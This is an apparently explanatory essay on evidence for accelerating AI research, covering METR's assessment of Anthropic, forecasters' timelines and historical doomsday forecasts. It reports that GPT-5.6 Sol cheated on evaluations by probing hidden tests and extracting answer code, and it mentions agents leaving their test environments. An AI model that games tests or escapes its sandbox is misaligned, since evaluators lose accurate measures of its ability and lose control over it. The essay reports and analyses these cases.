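Repeating the trial has become difficult. Bowley's *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that developers now rely on AI so heavily that they refuse to work without it, which leaves no control group. METR still thinks comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*), but nobody has found an easy way to organise this.

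METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured a whole company's output instead. Published on 5 November, it draws on access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents and the performance of unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

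The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score to compare older and newer models. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, the company made about two years of progress in one year.

METR drew the slightly broader conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and METR said it would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Research tends to yield diminishing returns, and much past progress came from more computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to double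 the pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Benjamin Todd had suggested in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, that a one-off jump in computing power might explain the strong models of early 2026. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

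Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls on the company's internal Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had estimated half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed does not carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Still, the two results can both be true, because if staff did 55 per cent of the research work at 12 times the old speed and the rest at the old speed, the whole would go about twice as fast.

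### How solid is the doubling?

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways. It was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

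The answer also depends heavily on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. He had expected a result like METR's, and he notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

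METR gives reasons why it may be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later year look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of the models' effects in the world. The bias towards checkable tasks is probably the most serious of these problems for anyone interested in the Singularity, because AI companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can mark, and the resulting gains may not extend to judgement about what to research.

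Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed it. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that readers got "the verdict without the evidence".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Until then, the redactions weaken the public case, but they don't suggest that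 the figure is too high, since METR saw the missing evidence and based its conclusion partly on it.

### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had published more cautious estimates weeks earlier. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, puts it at 1.7 times.

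The figures of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because their data come from different dates. According to Infobae, METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.7 figure falls well within the confidence interval around 1.9, so the two don't conflict.

The August statement rested mainly on judgement. Brinsa describes a private version of the same risk report, which METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Describing this as "not yet" two is accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

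Another difference is that the 1.9 covers all of Anthropic's progress on the index, whatever its cause, while Anthropic's August sentence was about AI's contribution. A company could double its pace without AI being responsible for the whole increase, and METR's own guess of 80 per cent implies something close to that.

METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public in November, was exaggerating its progress to impress investors. Anthropic also has a reason to understate its progress, because its safety policy requires further precautions once AI speeds up research beyond set thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated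 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two organisations had disagreed about this before. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion on automated research inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

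### Does the speed-up feed itself?

AI progress can double in pace without a self-improvement loop, and it has accelerated before because researchers found a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies were then using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and giving models more computing power to answer each question. Those changes could explain the acceleration even if AI systems did none of the research.

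The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of problem. If so, models may be improving faster mainly at what their developers train them to do, which is a much narrower result than an intelligence explosion.

Feedback can also be real but die out. If better AI first adds 50 per cent to the original pace of research, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the pace never more than doubles. A company in that position would report a doubling that came largely from AI, as METR reported for Anthropic, but would never see an explosion. METR's figure is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that the feedback is still too weak to cause one.

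METR concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop capabilities advancing over the next twelve months, and no strongly diminishing returns. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in its final view. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

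In the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-full-size experiments. That estimate looks too pessimistic if Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, and AI labour caused most of the speedup. But the company may have found more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power it used for training.

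People also remain involved at nearly every stage. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Some commentators cite the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments as evidence that AI is already escaping human direction, while others call them security failures.

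### How early could anyone tell?

Steady exponential growth and runaway growth look alike at first, and METR's index provides only a handful of new scores a year. Li and colleagues calculated how quickly an observer could tell the two kinds of growth apart under very favourable conditions. Their observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived, what the starting pace was, and how strongly progress would accelerate if it were accelerating. The observer only has to determine whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or whether each one speeds up the arrival of the next.

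With the paper's illustrative returns to research, each doubling of capability takes about 24 per cent less time than the one before. If every improvement is one doubling and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the ninth takes around two weeks, and capability reaches infinity after 19 months on average. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction needs to see about nine doublings. By then capability has grown 512-fold and less than two months remain, about 9 per cent of the expected time.

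The observer gets much more warning of an explosion if progress comes in many small steps rather than a few breakthroughs, because there are more arrival times to compare. The paper's approximate formula implies that the observer could settle the question with about a third of the expected time remaining if each improvement were 10 per cent, and with about 60 per cent remaining if each were 1 per cent.

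Nobody has the records that this test needs. Observers see benchmark scores, model releases and papers, and even counting papers is an unreliable way to count ideas. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. An observer who didn't know the starting pace would probably need around 60 per cent more improvements than one who did, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. No test that stops after a fixed number of improvements is guaranteed to detect acceleration if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak.

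The timing of runaway growth would be uncertain even if we knew it would eventually happen. As an illustration, the paper spreads probability across a published range for the returns to research. On that assumption, there is a 74 per cent chance that returns are high enough for an explosion. If they are, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years.

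The same model gives a rough deadline for preparations. If a response takes twelve months to put in place, a government that wants a 95 per cent chance of having it ready in time must start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the example above, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so even a government that started on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

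## Why do they say it is only a few years away?

In November 2026, several of the best-known AI forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of one another. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He runs the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). His main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. But most short timelines, including his earlier ones, come from a simpler method. Forecasters measure how capable AI is, assume the measure will keep growing as it has, and work out when it will reach a level they think would be enough to automate AI research.

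### Which event, and by when

Forecasts of "AGI", "automated research" and "superintelligence" concern different events that could be years apart. AI Futures uses three milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. It comes close to superintelligence, which would have to greatly exceed those experts.

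The companies use their own terms for what they expect. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by early 2027. The forecast came from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis by Redwood Research. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but the company gives no probability of meeting it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

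The most alarming statements came after METR's report. Mother Jones collected several, including some from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. On 22 November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived (Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving" (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

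| Who | Date stated | What they expect | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None given |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | By 2027; by the end of 2028 | About 30%; roughly 60% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | By January 2027; November 2027; April 2030 | 10%; 50%; 90% |
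| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures | August 2026 | Automated Coder | By January 2027; January 2029; January 2050 | 10%; 50%; 90% |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | August 2026 | Automated Coder | By June 2027; January 2030; October 2070 | 10%; 50%; 90% |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI | About now | None given |
| All authors of the AI Futures update | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | "Likely" |
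| The same authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | November 2026 | "Extreme superintelligence" | Within a year | None; she calls the extrapolation naive |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | Within six months | "A reasonable chance" |
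| Alexandr Wang, Meta | November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving" | None given |
| Elon Musk | November 2026 | Superintelligence and the Singularity | Already here | None given |

Clark's figures come from The Decoder's summary of his essay. Cotra was describing what some of the evidence would imply if extrapolated, and she told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Christiano was forecasting a catastrophe, which could happen with systems well short of superintelligence. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such extreme risks still expect them in a few years, not a few months.

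The three AI Futures forecasters work together and share a model, but in August their medians (the date by which each thought an Automated Coder was as likely as not to have arrived) differed by more than two years. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Reporting only a median, or only the earliest of the three, makes the group sound much surer than it was.

All these AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, which is already partly untrue. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and TheWrap quotes a post in which Wang said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. Delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow a company's internal research. But if governments or companies did pause development, the milestones would come later, and that wouldn't prove the forecasters wrong.

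### From a trend to a date

Forecasters who predict a date from past progress have to choose a measure of capability, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level would be enough to automate research. They also have to assume a speed of takeoff to predict when superintelligence would follow.

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure. It is based on how long software tasks take people, and forecasters usually quote the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at at least 16 hours.

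The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were about four months.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate research. One candidate is a working month, about 167 hours, since an AI that could complete month-long projects might do much of a researcher's job. That is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings, so AI would reach it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months. A stricter forecaster might require a working year of 2,000 hours, because choosing and completing a research programme takes longer than carrying out one project.

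| Horizon in March 2026 | Level required | Doublings needed | At 4 months a doubling | At 7 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 167 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 3 hours (80% success) | 167 hours | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| 3 hours (80% success) | 2,000 hours | 9.4 | Spring 2029 | Late summer 2031 |

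An AI that fails half the time would be a poor replacement for a researcher, so the lower half of the table uses an 80 per cent success rate. At that level of success, the model's horizon was only about three hours. Starting from three hours adds 2.4 doublings, which delays the date by about ten months at the faster rate and seventeen at the slower one. The table's dates therefore range from spring 2027 to 2031, although every row starts from the same tests of the same model.

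METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is close to the faster trend, under which a horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every four months, would have reached about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI launched Astra. If the horizon grows at the new rate from 40 hours in September, it would reach a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in spring 2028.

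None of these is a date for superintelligence. It could follow automated research within months, or many years later if ideas get harder to find or there are too few chips for experiments. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 40 per cent chance to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. She must then think that, if the researcher arrives in 2027, there is a two-in-three chance that an AI better than the experts at almost everything will arrive by the end of the year. The figures from AI Futures imply a takeoff of roughly this speed.

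In August, the group had changed its model so that a company must train a new AI before it benefits from improvements to its software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Its November update also used a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which reaches superintelligence in about a year. But Davidson's result assumes that software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, and the economists who have tried to test that assumption have found evidence for and against it.

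### Replacing the time horizon

Lifland and colleagues see serious weaknesses in the time-horizon method. They don't know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling should come faster than the last, and the answer can greatly change the predicted date.

In August they therefore turned to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is 2, engineers work twice as fast. The method assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which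 also drew on a fuller model and other evidence, was six months earlier.

The required level matters less for uplift than for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 would delay the Automated Coder by less than four months. The starting value matters more, since starting from 1.2 would delay it by about a year. METR's study of developers, published in February, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

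The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the gain over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the last survey followed an unusually strong model. They accepted that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argued that this would distort the trend only if the overestimate had grown. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. With three and a half months, his simple calculation would have given November 2027.

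### What changed in November

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's report on Anthropic as showing that AI alone has made the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They estimate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that events were moving at only 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

They then made several new estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The first assumes that AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, keeps improving at its recent rate, which gives July or September 2027. Many forecasters see this skill as the main thing AI researchers still lack. Projecting from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027. They also ran their full model and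 kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. The median date in these was February 2027, but it was later when the histories also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

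The result was also unlikely under the group's own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. This may mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement was wrong, or some of each. An error in the measurement deserves a good deal of weight, because METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3. The group acknowledged that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

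Data from OpenAI strengthen that doubt. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI released research in mid-November with more detailed evidence than METR could publish about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, though its researchers valued AI's help highly and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. One company would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic could be that company. But the same cause should affect both companies, so a forecast based on Anthropic alone needs an explanation of why OpenAI has benefited so much less.

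AI Futures has revised its forecasts often, publicly and in both directions, as forecasters should when evidence arrives. At the end of 2025 it published a new model that put superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. His median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. Lifland's median for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in November alone. But if one report can move a median by three years, the median was never very certain, and another report could move it back.

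Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Wang's argument from mathematics

Wang reached a similar conclusion without fitting a curve. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Wang took this as evidence that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back.

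Wang compared it with December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. Those problems already demanded more reasoning than most engineering or office work, but AI could not yet do most of that work. Over the next two years it gained specialist expertise and became more independent, and Wang now considers coding "nearly solved". He expects the same to happen again from a much higher starting point. AI research, he wrote, is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis" (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)), so AI should be able to automate it and then improve itself.

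The proof is probably sound. Common Dreams described it as unverified, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says that it has passed several important computer checks and that independent mathematicians quoted by Scientific American consider it almost certainly valid. It is harder to tell whether ability in mathematics predicts research ability in general. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step. An AI researcher has to choose which of many plausible experiments to run for a month, and may not find out for weeks whether the choice was good.

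Wang lists the remaining gaps as specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, the last of which is the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to solve hard, well-defined problems, but it is little help in predicting how fast those gaps will close. He gives no date for superintelligence and says only that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. In a follow-up, he said that the path was "not inevitable" and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement.

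### How much can the time horizon bear?

The 16-hour figure was a lower bound. METR had too few tasks of that length to measure how far Mythos Preview could exceed it, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its tests at the time. The true starting point could have been higher, which would make every date in the upper half of the table earlier. If it was 32 hours, each of those dates would be one doubling time earlier.

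Cheating also makes the numbers harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted these attempts as successes, failures or neither. A model clever enough to cheat may be more capable than its score without cheating suggests, but undetected cheating would exaggerate its ability at the task.

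METR's November tests include much longer tasks, but their lengths are partly estimates of how long people would need. Timing skilled people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and month-long tasks would take longer and cost more. The measurements therefore become less direct as AI approaches the levels that matter for these forecasts.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work, because a computer must be able to mark the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check and the work needs no new ideas. Models had exceeded its author's expectations on such work several times. Faisal reports that in METR's November tests no model reached the required standard on tasks that depend on judgement.

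Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own workplaces, and finds that AI succeeds only at much shorter tasks there. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would have predicted. A forecast based on workplace data would give a later date, because AI starts from shorter tasks and improves more slowly in that data. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company hasn't published anything as detailed.

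GDPx, a new test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, also shows how poorly AI agents can do on realistic work. It covers eleven fields and gives agents up to eight hours for each task, often in a cluttered setting such as a folder of thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters hindered some models in biology and cybersecurity, and the start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit from showing where models fail. Even so, a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a company can hand an AI any week-long job.

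Believers can answer that automated research requires AI to be good at AI research, not law, and that much of AI research is software with measurable results. That is a fair reply to GDPx but a weaker one to Naam, whose data come partly from research tasks inside an AI company.

### Three reasons to expect slower progress

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. Recent progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs, which can't keep growing at the same rate forever. If computing power for training kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, training in three years would need 64 to 125 times today's amount, and cheaper chips would offset only part of the added cost.

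A slowdown would delay distant milestones far more than near ones. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months until the end of 2026 and every eight months after that, it would still reach one working month in August 2027, only a few months later than on the original trend. But it would reach one working year at the end of 2029 instead of mid-2028. People who expect automated research in 2027 can therefore accept much of Ord's argument. They also point out that METR found no shortage of computing power likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, and that AI researchers might make up for slower growth in chips.

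Gary Marcus has long complained that language models are unreliable, and he dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. Small error rates add up over a long project. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, finishes without an error only 36 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to 82 per cent.

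The usual reply is that agents can check their work and try again. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. But someone must be able to recognise the success, which is much easier for code that either runs or doesn't than for a research proposal whose value nobody will know for months. Reliability is therefore a weaker objection to automated coding than to automated research, which is one reason to treat them as separate milestones.

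Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the companies are using the wrong method. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, these models' abilities may level off before they reach anything like AGI. But models below human level could still start the loop if they became good enough at AI research to help find the method LeCun thinks is missing. His objection would defeat the case for short timelines only if that research also requires the abilities the models lack. The agents' failures on tasks that need judgement are some evidence that it does.

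Believers also reply that their recent forecasts have been wrong less often than those of people who predicted slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Todd found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

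## How have earlier dates fared?

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on that date. The date has now passed, in the same month that several AI forecasters moved their predicted date for the intelligence explosion forward to 2027. The paper's forecast extended an accelerating trend, as many AI forecasts do now.

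### A curve that fitted two thousand years

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different. Because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population should be better at overcoming hazards and feeding itself. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which amounts to an r of about 2 in the growth equation for AI. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates their result as:

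N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the world population and t is the year. The formula typically missed the 24 historical estimates by only about 7 per cent. For July 2020, however, it gives 28.6 billion people, which is 3.7 times the actual number that Live Science's *How many people are in the world?* puts at about 7.8 billion.

None of the three expected the population to become infinite. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. But they meant the year more seriously and gave it a margin of error of five and a half years.

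Accounts differ on when the forecast went wrong. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to the 1960s, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates it to about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. Separating the growth rate from the total population resolves most of the disagreement. The Jamaica Observer's *Number of people reaching age 100 years never greater* puts peak population growth at 2.1 per cent a year, between 1965 and 1970. The formula gave only 1.7 per cent for those years. Under the formula, growth should then have passed 2.1 per cent around 1980 and kept rising, but it was already slowing. The earlier surplus kept the total ahead of the curve for years, and in 1987 Umpleby published a paper called "World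 Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The formula stopped being valid because better technology stopped leading to more births. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended a cut of about that size, but their formula could not represent people choosing smaller families. Their margin of error for the date assumed that the formula would stay valid.

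A close fit can also hide changes in the past. Yakovenko finds that the hyperbolic curve describes population growth only from about 1700 to 2000, and that growth followed a slower pattern before then. His replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. It may soon prove wrong too, since the United Nations (2024) already put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* calculates that the same method, applied to data up to 1973, would also have predicted an economic doomsday, with world output becoming infinite on 23 July 2005.

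Li and colleagues point out that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Software doesn't need people to have more children, since a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips. That removes the reason von Foerster's forecast failed, but the feedback loop could still weaken for another reason the formula leaves out.

### The record on machine intelligence

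Predictions about machines have a mixed record, partly because many of the dates are still to come. The last row of the table comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Who, and when | What they expected | Date given | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Technological progress resembling "a straight line to infinity" | By 2025 | Wrong |
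| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer that fools 30 per cent of questioners | About 2000 | Late; chatbots managed it in the 2020s |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the processing power of a brain | 2010 | Right about the hardware |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
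| Moravec, late 1990s | Robots as intelligent as people | 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer that passes the Turing test; the Singularity | 2029; 2045 | Open |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | A machine that can do most human jobs | 10% by 2022; 50% by 2040; 90% by 2075 | First date passed |

Adams's wording comes from Fisher and Severini. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030", so his forecast has a little over four years left. He also wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, meaning by 2023, which looks too early.

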